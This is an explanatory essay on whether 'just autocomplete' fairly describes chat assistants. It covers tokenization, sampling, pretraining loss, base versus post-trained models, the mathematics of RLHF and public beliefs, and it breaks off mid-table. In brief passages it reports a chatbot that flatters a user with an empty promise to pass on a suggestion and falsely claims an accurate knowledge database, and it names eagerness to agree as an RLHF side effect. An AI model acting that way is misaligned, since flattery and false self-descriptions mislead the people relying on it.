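# "Just autocomplete" as a description of chat assistants

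## How a text predictor becomes a chat assistant

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are often described as "just autocomplete", which likens them to the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word of a message. Variants include "glorified autocomplete", "spicy autocomplete" and "word guessing program". These descriptions have a factual basis. Developers build large language models, the neural networks at the center of these products, by training them to repeatedly predict the next piece of existing text. They then train the models further, for other purposes, before the models answer users. People disagree about whether the description still fits after this further training.

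The phrase "just autocomplete" usually comes with a conclusion about what language models can do. The Bullshit Machines' online lesson *Autocomplete in Overdrive* teaches students that language models are predictive text generators, and then that they should not think such models capable of logical reasoning. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, counts "just autocomplete" among the slogans that present a real feature of the technology as the whole of it. Judging between these views requires knowing how a text predictor works and how developers turn it into an assistant.

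### Tokens, probabilities and the training loss

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program splits the text before the network receives it, and the splits may not fall where a linguist would put them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Numbers can also be split inconsistently. The earlier GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41".

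Given a run of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution over the next token, in which the probabilities add up to 1. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed to a teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, that runs the small model GPT-2 in a web browser and displays this step. After "the sky is", the most probable token is "blue", but every other token in the vocabulary also has some probability, usually a very small one.

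Once the network has computed a distribution, a separate procedure picks one token from it, and developers can choose how. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A "temperature" setting flattens or sharpens the distribution, which makes less probable tokens more or less likely to be drawn. "Top-p" sampling limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together hold a fixed share of the probability. The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer text. The University of Central Florida's *How do generative AI tools like ChatGPT work* explains that this loop is why ChatGPT appears to type its replies.

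Sampling is also why the same network can give different answers to the same question. Lin distinguishes the distribution from any one sample drawn from it. The cautious, even tone people associate with chatbots comes partly from low temperature settings and long hidden instructions, and a developer could change both without altering the network.

The probabilities come from training. Before training, the network's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) are random, and its predictions are no better than chance. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed it a very large body of text, including websites, books, articles and computer code. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over billions of such steps, the network becomes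 a very good predictor. During this stage it only predicts tokens in existing text, but when it is later used to generate text, it has to continue from its own earlier choices.

The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token:

loss = −ln p(true token)

If the network gave the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Repeating this for the other tokens and averaging the results gives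 the loss for the sentence.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of its models' next-token prediction loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held back from training. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*, a report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. A network would score 0.99 if it gave the true token a probability of 0.37 every time, and 0.76 if it gave 0.47. Code is more regular than most prose, so these numbers do not apply to other kinds of text, but they do show that developers still care about next-token prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining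 loss*, calculated from the same record, which covers 13 models, that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or politeness, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one. Millière and Buckner write that models at this stage have no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful or inoffensive language.

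### A base model at work

A base model is a network that has only been through pretraining. Few people have used one, because the companies' chat products all run on models with further training. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued against the autocomplete description in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). To show readers the difference for that article, she installed the base version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on her laptop.

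Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2. The answer is Rutherford B. Hayes, but GPT-2 gave no name. It continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and finished with an election to Congress in 1887. The wording resembles a book of political history, but the facts are invented. According to Piper, in GPT-2's training text, a fragment like this usually leads to more about the person, and a question is often followed by something other than its answer.

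Next Piper added an instruction, "answer in iambic pentameter". A base model such as GPT-2 treats those words as more text to continue. GPT-2 produced a passage about a question that had taken some time to answer, and about a Mrs. Taylor who buried the old question among the old documents when she died in 1899. Claude wrote a poem whose first line named Hayes. The poem was not good, and Claude found fault with its meter and clichés when Piper asked for a critique, but it was plainly an attempt to do what she had asked. A third prompt told GPT-2 to say something incredibly racist. GPT-2 completed the sentence as though quoting someone and drifted into what reads like an online argument about racism, neither complying nor refusing.

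Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, so some of what went wrong on her laptop came from gaps in a small model's knowledge that a larger base model would not have. A similar comparison using a far stronger model separates those gaps from the effects of not being trained as an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling, followed by a stray search query about plant varieties and a calendar note for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built by training that base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model could supply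 the fact but had no tendency to treat the words as a request that a reply could satisfy.

A user can work around this by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is the answer they want. For example, if a prompt gives several English sentences with their French translations and ends with a new English sentence, the most likely next text is a French translation, and a capable base model will write one. Millière and Buckner describe this technique, few-shot prompting, as a form of pattern completion. A base model can do a good deal of useful work when prompted this way, but an assistant's users don't have to construct such prompts.

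### From base model to assistant

Post-training is the training that removes this burden from the user. Lambert divides it into three kinds, which developers often apply in the order below, though they also mix and repeat them.

In the first step, instruction tuning, developers continue training the base model with the same next-token loss, but on a much smaller collection of requests paired with good replies. The model learns the question-and-answer format and learns to carry out instructions.

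The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and training adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher with the second model. That model scores each reply as a whole, not token by token.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is the newest kind. The model attempts a task such as solving a mathematics problem with a known solution or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. An automatic check marks the attempt, and training makes the token sequences that led to success more probable. Microsoft AI (2026) described a reinforcement learning stage for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 that was built to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. This work has taken a small share of total computing in some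 well-known cases. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its model R1, against 2.8 million on pretraining the base. He adds that developers have since been spending much more on post-training.

All three stages change the weights set in pretraining, but the final addition, the product built around the model, does not. When someone types a question into a chat window, the company's software puts hidden instructions before it, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. These instructions can be oddly specific. Willison (2026) quoted a line from OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex that forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless clearly relevant to the user's query.

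The product may also give the model tools, such as web search or a place to run code. The model writes tokens that form a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Lin cites a test in which adding retrieved documents to GPT-4's prompts raised its factual accuracy by 33 to 49 percent. Tool use can depend on the model's training as well as the software around it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the company trained both models to reason about when and how to use their tools.

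People who know the technology disagree about how much each stage contributes. Piper writes that almost all of an assistant's visible intelligent behavior comes from the work done after pretraining. Pachocki holds nearly the reverse, that the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI's loss figures offer some support for both views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Since then the base models have improved quickly again. Mowshowitz's inference is indirect because the loss measures only the base model, and he notes that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into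 tokens may have affected the comparison.

### Four claims in one sentence

"It just predicts the next word" can mean several things, and people who argue over it often have different meanings in mind.

The *training claim* is that developers trained the system to predict the next token. It concerns the system's history, so one would check it against the record of each stage of the system's development.

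The *output claim* is that the system produces text one token at a time, repeatedly scoring the possible next tokens, drawing one from the resulting probability distribution, and appending it to the text. The claim does not specify how the network computes those probabilities.

The *process claim* is that predicting the next word is all the system does, or all that goes on inside it, when it answers. This is a much stronger claim, and it depends on the word "just". Testing it requires evidence about the inside of the network and some agreement on what would count as doing more than predicting.

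The *limit claim* is that, because the system works by predicting text, it cannot reason, understand, plan or do some particular task. This is the claim most people care about. Defending it requires showing both that the system fails at the task and that the failure follows from prediction.

Whether one of the four claims is true doesn't settle whether the others are. A network trained only on wins and losses in a game where players type their moves might well produce those moves token by token from a distribution, which would make the output claim true of it and the training claim false. Conversely, a company could pretrain a network on next-token prediction and then use it only to sort mail into folders. The training claim would then be true and the output claim false, because the network would never generate text.

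Describing how a model works does not by itself show what it cannot do. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot have a capacity because its operations are only next-token predictions, without showing that such a system must lack it. They compare this to a piano, which can be fairly described as hammers striking strings and still produces harmony. A model can also have a real limit with a cause other than next-token prediction. The language models of a few years ago often got arithmetic with long numbers wrong, and Millière and Buckner attribute much of that to how the tokenizer split the digits, as with 941.

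## How the description passed from GPT-2 and GPT-3 to ChatGPT and its successors

The people who first compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 with predictive text were describing base models, which OpenAI had not yet post-trained. The comparison was fair, because a user typed an opening and the model continued it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 as predictive text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of text (Dale, *GPT-3*, 2020). The company at first withheld the full model because it feared misuse, then released it in stages up to November 2019. The warning drew journalists' attention. John Seabrook wrote an interactive article about predictive-text technology in The New Yorker that let readers see how GPT-2 would continue the preceding text. GPT-3 followed in 2020. It was the same kind of system but more than a hundred times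 larger, with 175 billion parameters and a training corpus of 499 billion tokens.

Dale collected eight headlines about GPT-3 from the technology and general press, and none of them contains the word "autocomplete". Journalists used other comparisons. In July 2020, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* called the model a "vast, eclectic scrapbook" of snippets that it glues together on demand. That comparison is less accurate than the one to a phone keyboard, because a scrapbook holds copies, while GPT-3 computes probabilities from its weights.

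The keyboard comparison appeared the same month in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays on the philosophy website Daily Nous by nine contributors, including Zimmermann and Askell. Henry Shevlin wrote that "in the most abstract sense" GPT-3 was not very different from the predictive text generators in mobile phones. He added that using it felt radically different from using GPT-2, because it kept track of a conversation, adapted to criticism and seemed to construct arguments. Shevlin did not think GPT-3 had a mind, but he did not treat the comparison as a limit on what it could do. Similarly, David Chalmers called GPT-3's training a mindless analysis of the statistics of language, but argued that doing this really well requires some of the capacities of general intelligence, and he saw glimmers of them in GPT-3.

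Some of these philosophers' observations apply only to base models such as GPT-3. Chalmers noted that GPT-3 seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text, and likened it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that if a user opened with "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", GPT-3 would refer to itself as Sarah and speak well of science, and that it would likewise become Bob if the user opened as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. She attributed this to its training on text by many different people. Given the same opening, an assistant such as ChatGPT greets Sarah and continues to speak as ChatGPT.

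People already disputed the process claim in 2020, even for a base model. In a long comment below the essays, someone who was evidently the philosopher Cameron Buckner (the commenter cites Buckner's 2018 paper as their own) objected that several contributors had called GPT-3's processing mindless without much argument. The commenter wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word, and that one could fairly read the network's final layer as "just" a prediction, but that before that layer the network builds dozens of other representations of every word and of its relations to the rest of the text.

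Dale argued that only a "fortuitous alignment of its textual statistics" inclined GPT-3 toward true statements, so nobody should use it where the truth of the output matters. This was a reasonable inference about GPT-3, because no stage of its training had rewarded a correct answer over a plausible one. Developers have since added stages that do. Assistants still make factual errors, but their frequency now has to be measured rather than deduced from the pretraining loss.

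### "Stochastic parrots"

Two of the Daily Nous contributors compared language models to parrots. Regina Rini imagined people chatting online without checking whether they were talking to a human or to an "all-electronic statistical parrot". Justin Khoo wrote that bots speak only in the sense that parrots do, stringing words together without communicating anything.

The better-known phrase came a year later, from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and much of the argument is about the drawbacks of scale, including the energy that training consumes. The paper also raises concerns about where the training text comes from. Lin cites it for the point that pretraining passes on the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its data. The title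 comes from the claim that a model stitches together linguistic forms without reference to meaning, which is only one part of what Lin calls a broad critique of scale, data and the harms of synthetic human-like text.

A reader of the Daily Nous essays pointed to a precedent for the claim about meaning, a 2020 paper in which Bender and Koller used similar arguments to suggest that models trained only on raw text will not fully understand language. GPT-3 was trained only on raw text, but that is not obviously true of an assistant, whose developers have also used people's judgments of its replies and the results of running its code. An argument about text-only training does not settle whether these additions supply meaning.

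In later use the phrase lost most of this content. Lin calls this later version a "folk theory", an informal explanatory model that people use to make sense of a technology. The same thing happened to the writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG" of the web, which began as an analogy with file compression, and to "bullshit generators", which originally relied on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as indifference to truth. People took each phrase out of its argument and reused it as a general account of what language models are. The 2021 paper's concerns about energy and data do not depend on that account, because even if an assistant understood every word it produced, critics could still object to the energy used to train it or to the sources of its training text.

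### ChatGPT

Early in 2022, OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the results InstructGPT. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a summer 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, calls it ironic that ChatGPT gave rise to endless claims about next-word prediction, since it was the first language model that began to move away from it. InstructGPT has a better claim to be first, but few people outside the industry used it, so the first language model most of the public encountered had already been trained with RLHF.

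The New Atlantis essay says that RLHF usually adjusts the weights only slightly, and that the models of 2024 were still largely representations of the internet. It argues that the change grows as developers do more reinforcement learning, so the next-word description becomes steadily less helpful.

The 2023 blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* shows how the older description carried over. It supports its title with a conversation in which "GPT3" answers every question, denies being a fancy version of autocomplete, and describes itself as a chatbot designed to provide information. The system also accepts a suggestion that its developers should hire journalists and promises to pass the idea on. As Askell had described, GPT-3 as OpenAI first trained it tended to continue a text and adopt whatever identity the text implied. By 2023 OpenAI also offered versions tuned to follow instructions,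 and the transcript fits one of those. The promise was empty, which was part of the post's point, but eagerness to agree with the user is a poor example of autocomplete, and The New Atlantis lists it among the known side effects of RLHF.

A post on the technology site OSnews, apparently from early 2023, describes ChatGPT and similar systems in the same way: "All they do is statistically predict the best next sequence of words". The magazine article it quotes reports that OpenAI paid workers, including some in Kenya, to read and label the worst material so that the company could remove it. This account mentions human judgment only as a way of cleaning the text and omits the use of human preferences to train the model's replies.

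### Official guidance and the press

The judiciary of England and Wales has defined large language models for its judges since 2023. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated October 8, describes them as models that "learn to predict the next best word or part of a word" after training on enormous quantities of text. The definition is nearly identical in the first edition, from December 2023, and in the April 2025 edition (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). The October 2025 text is still current, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026, lists it as the latest update.

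The editors did revise other entries. Their examples of chatbots were ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing Chat in the first edition, and are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Meta AI in the latest. All of these are assistants, and the definition describes only the first stage of their training. The October 2025 glossary defines "alignment" as any process that brings AI systems into line with organizational goals or ethical principles, with "de-biasing" as the example, but it does not mention training on human preferences. Yet the guidance for judges lists leftover refusals, such as "as an AI language model, I can't", among the signs of chatbot text. The New Atlantis attributes phrases like this to RLHF. A base model has no tendency to refuse, so judges who check for this sign are looking for an effect of the training that the glossary omits.

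The definition still serves the purpose of the guidance, which is to stop judges from relying on invented cases. The judiciary warns that public chatbots do not draw their answers from authoritative databases and that the most likely combination of words may not be the most accurate answer. It also says that current public chatbots do not produce convincing legal analysis or reasoning. The judiciary does not derive this claim about the chatbots' limits from the definition, and the next model could make it false even if the definition remained true.

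Journalists use the same description to explain errors. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024), about Americans' distrust of chatbots for election information, attributes both the sophistication and the mistakes of large AI models to their ability to "predict the most plausible next word in a sentence". The story includes models that generate images, video and audio, so it extends a description of text models to systems that may not produce words.

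The description is also common among people who know the technology well. After a journalist called language models black boxes, the newsletter Today in Tabs replied that humanity understands them perfectly well, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy had written a working one in 200 lines of code, and only "differences of scale and efficiency" separate it from the leading companies' models. A short program can show how pretraining and sampling work. But the leading companies also train their models on human preferences, which is not a difference of scale or efficiency, and reading the code that trains a network doesn't reveal what the network has learned.

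Other experts use the definition without any intention of belittling the models. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, tells mathematicians that a language model is "a machine that predicts the next token". Liu then gives a formal version:

p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V)

Here V is the vocabulary, V^Fin is the set of all finite sequences of tokens, Δ(V) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and θ stands for the weights. The model takes in any finite sequence and returns a distribution over the next token. The formula doesn't depend on how developers arrived at θ, so it fits GPT-2 and the latest assistant equally well. Liu's notes also list what such systems have helped to do, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced on November 20, 2026. For Liu, the definition describes the model's input and output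 and has no bearing on how good the output can be.

### What the public believes

Most Americans do not think of chatbots as autocomplete. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. They weighted the results to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Forty-five percent chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", and 28 percent chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". The education scholar Punya Mishra, who analyzed the full dataset in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), counts the second answer as correct. Another 21 percent thought the system follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background writes each answer.

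Regular chatbot users gave similar answers, with 44 percent choosing the database and 27 percent choosing guessing. Users were also no better informed about fabricated answers; 49 percent knew what a "hallucination" is in this context, against 52 percent of non-users. Mishra worries that people who believe a chatbot retrieves verified facts will trust it too much. The chatbot in the "spicy autocomplete" transcript encouraged that belief by claiming to have a large database of knowledge that its developers kept accurate.

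People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database understand it better once they learn that it predicts words. Prediction explains why a chatbot can produce a court case that never existed, which a lookup would not do. The debate over "just autocomplete" is mostly among people who already know that chatbots predict words.

The poll cannot measure how many people hold a more accurate view than the next-word account, because none of the options mentions later training. On the closest question, about how AI systems learn to write, 39 percent chose the answer Mishra considers most accurate, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 23 percent said that "people typed in answers to millions of questions", which Mishra counts as wrong. That answer is wrong about pretraining, but it loosely fits instruction tuning, for which people have written many of the example replies. Some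 of those respondents may have had a rough idea of instruction tuning, which the "correct" answer omits.

Other research suggests that the public is moving away from the autocomplete picture without adopting the database picture. Cheng and colleagues (2026), cited by Lin, studied the metaphors Americans use for AI and found that people increasingly see it as warm and human-like.

### Harper, Piper and their readers

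In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that people misjudge AI because they do not know how it works. He wrote that large language models are "impressive probability gadgets" that produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to come next, and that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything at all. Harper was writing about ChatGPT and its competitors, two and a half years into the era of RLHF. His account begins with the output claim, adds the process claim with "not by thinking", and ends with the limit claim.

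Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument in 2026, calling the idea that AI systems only predict the next word "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath had coined for misleading climate statistics. Heath meant claims that circulate among educated readers and are rarely technically false, but are framed in a way that leads most readers to the wrong conclusion. The accurate version is often somewhere in the text. Piper thought Harper's article fitted the pattern because it has citations and correct technical details but leaves its readers knowing less than before.

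Piper bases her argument from training on the contrast with GPT-2 and on the stages that follow pretraining. She adds that an assistant will, if asked, write grammatical text that is very surprising in its context. She asks how a model could produce the least likely next token if it could only produce the most likely one. She concludes that next-token prediction is better seen as an ability the model has and can use, even in reverse, than as what the model is.

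When a user asks for surprising text, a model that produces it is still giving a likely continuation of the conversation as a whole, so the puzzle is weaker than it looks. The example does count against the cruder idea that the model always supplies the most common phrase. Few defenders of the autocomplete description would insist on that idea, though many readers probably have it in mind.

Piper's other argument rests on what assistants do. While writing the article, she was using Claude to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she told Claude that there was a screenshot on her desktop. Claude found the image, read the error message, and diagnosed and fixed the fault, after which the game ran. One such success is enough to refute a claim that assistants cannot do a particular task. It does not settle whether Claude understands anything, which was Harper's claim, and Piper does not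 claim that it does. She replies that critics who mean consciousness should argue about consciousness, because token prediction is then irrelevant.

One reader answered that Harper was right and that "all LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." Fine-tuning and hidden prompts shift the distribution of predictions, the reader argued, but almost all the information in the model comes from the base model. The reader suspected that Piper was only reporting how the product felt to use, and said that companies spend heavily to make it feel like a mind. Another reader shared Piper's impatience with talk of parrots but complained that people were treating the refutation of that talk as proof that superintelligence was five or ten years away.

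The reader who defended Harper is correct about the output claim, and Piper goes too far when she calls Harper's sentence about statistically informed guesses false of ChatGPT. Lin, who opposes the slogan, says that even inside a product with tools, each call to the model "still consists of next-token prediction". But this does not make the rest of what Harper wrote correct. A process that ends in a distribution over tokens might or might not involve something worth calling thinking, and we cannot tell which from the format of the output. The word "likely" in his sentence also means something different for an assistant. For GPT-2, it meant likely in the kind of text that people had already written. An assistant's probabilities come from weights that its developers have since adjusted to favor replies that people prefer and answers that pass tests.

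### Lin's taxonomy

Lin's *Six misconceptions* places the dispute in a more general scheme based on four distinctions: between the pretraining objective and the deployed system, between the distribution a model has learned and any one sample from it, between the different places where a product stores information, and between competence at tasks and agency. Lin uses them to diagnose six common errors, some too generous to the models and others too dismissive of them. Lin identifies the "kernel truth" in each error, the distinction it overlooks, and a question that would expose it.

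"Just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" are partly accurate, because developers train base models to predict the next token on large bodies of text. But the pretraining objective is not a complete account of the deployed system. Lin asks how the behavior changes when someone gives the model tools or connects it to a system that feeds results back to it. The main example is GeneGPT, in which researchers connected the language model Codex to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The same kind of predictor was used in both cases, and the tools accounted for much of the difference in scores.

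GeneGPT is good evidence that nobody can infer a product's abilities from its pretraining objective. It is less useful against the claim that the underlying model is still autocomplete, since the databases could explain the improvement. The stronger answer to that claim, which Lin makes more briefly, is that instruction tuning and RLHF alter the distribution itself. Lin also describes current models as next-token predictors "trained by cross-entropy minimization", which is accurate for pretraining and instruction tuning but leaves out reinforcement learning.

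Lin then applies the scheme to the AI policies of scientific publishers and psychology associations, as they stood on April 1, 2026. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin argues that this wording presents text prediction as naturally opposed to scientific accuracy and leaves out products that search the literature and check their claims. That reading is a little harsh, since the APS says only that models *can* generate such content, which is true. Lin has a better case against a statement in the policies of both the APS and the publisher SAGE that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This is a limit claim in a rule for authors, with no task or test for checking it.

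Like the judges' glossary, the policies contain little about fine-tuning or RLHF. Some official documents do cover it. According to Lin, a 2024 profile of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes pretrained, adapted and deployed systems and recommends documenting fine-tuning. The publishers' examples are a selection, so they show that such wording exists but not how common it is. The wording may also have little practical effect. Lin cites an analysis by He and Bu (2026), which found that about 70 percent of journals had adopted AI policies and that the use of AI in writing rose at similar rates in journals with and without them.

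### Why the description keeps returning

One reason people give for using the phrase is that it counters hype. The OSnews post said, "I'm much more worried about smart people falling for the hype" than about dangerous machines. A commenter there conceded that "glorified autocomplete" was an oversimplification but defended it because it "can help realign perceptions to be closer to reality". Concern about hype is as old as the comparison. In 2020 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the excitement about GPT-3 was "way too much". Piper suspects that people also use the phrase because they find it reassuring to hear that nothing intelligent is going on, though the people she criticizes have not said so.

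People also return to the phrase because it corrects the belief that chatbots look up their answers. The judges' guidance and Mishra's commentary on the poll both use next-word prediction to explain why a fluent answer may be false. They can explain this without describing post-training.

People probably carry the description from one system to another partly because the systems share names. "GPT-3" referred to a base model in 2020 and, loosely, to a chatbot in 2023, and "large language model" has always covered both. Even "base model" is ambiguous, since Liu applies it to GPT-5.5 Pro, a fully trained assistant, to distinguish the model from the software around it. The "spicy autocomplete" post looks like an example of shared names having this effect, but the explanation is an inference that nobody in this debate has tested.

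The order in which people learn the subject may have a similar effect. Liu's explanation of what a language model is begins with next-token prediction, and Karpathy's program gives programmers a complete model in 200 lines. Teachers have good reason to start with pretraining, because it comes first and is easier to explain than the later stages of training. Students who stop after the first lesson may go on to describe assistants as autocomplete, but this is conjecture.

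The least supported explanation is that people believe in next-word prediction because they watch the words appear one after another. Regular users see replies appear this way more than anyone, but in the Searchlight poll they chose the next-word answer no more often than the public as a whole, so the poll gives no sign of a general effect. The display does seem to influence some people, since one OSnews commenter felt the need to argue that a fair measure of intelligence should consider what the words mean, not that they come out in sequence.

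## What training on human preferences changes

The training claim is true of pretraining, the first stage of every chat assistant's training. Whether it is true of later stages depends on what developers do in them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's later stages for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wrote that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They blamed this difference for GPT-3's tendency to make up facts and ignore instructions, and trained the model further to correct it.

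### Example answers and comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a range of prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss, so the training claim still holds, with two qualifications. First, developers usually compute the loss only on the reply, as Lambert explains, so this stage doesn't train the model to predict what users write. Second, OpenAI's researchers put people's preferences ahead of a low loss. The model began to overfit after one pass through the examples, as its loss on held-out examples stopped improving. They made 16 passes anyway, because people preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

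The contractors also ranked answers that the model had written, between four and nine for each prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model. They took a smaller instruction-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, removed the layer that scores tokens, and trained it to produce a single number for a prompt and an answer. For one pair, the loss is:

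loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ is the rejected answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would choose y₁. If the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, that probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the contractor had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 3.05. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between scores.

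The reward model also makes predictions, but it predicts which of two answers a person will choose, not the wording of a text. Those choices are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data wasn't used in training about 70 percent of the time. The choices also depended on the company's priorities. The researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

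### The objective

In the last step, the model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) that come without example answers, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights. Simple versions compare each answer's score with a baseline, such as the average for several answers to the same prompt. They make the tokens of an answer more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below.

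Developers do not simply maximize the score. For a prompt x, the standard objective is:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The model in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to the whole answer y, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of answers drawn from π. The starting model is π₀, which for InstructGPT was the instruction-tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It equals zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows when π gives high probability to answers that were improbable under π₀. Developers choose the positive number β, and the smaller it is, the further the model can move from π₀ to get a higher score.

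In addition to the reward and the KL penalty, InstructGPT's objective included a next-token prediction term, the average log-probability of text from the pretraining data multiplied by a constant. Ouyang and colleagues added it because the model had otherwise become worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI therefore continued to train InstructGPT on next-token prediction after the first stage.

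### The ideal solution

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. The derivation below follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with the steps slightly rearranged. Written as a sum over all possible answers, the objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))]

Now define a new distribution, π*, by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z(x), so that the results add up to 1:

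π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Substituting this for r in the objective makes π₀ cancel, which leaves:

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the solution is often written as π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

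Suppose the prompt asks who was president in 1880, and the starting model is a base model that can continue only with another quiz question, an invented biography or the right answer. The rewards in this example are made up.

| Continuation | Starting probability | Reward | Ideal probability, β = 1 | Ideal probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another quiz question | 0.70 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
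| Invented biography | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Right answer | 0.05 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

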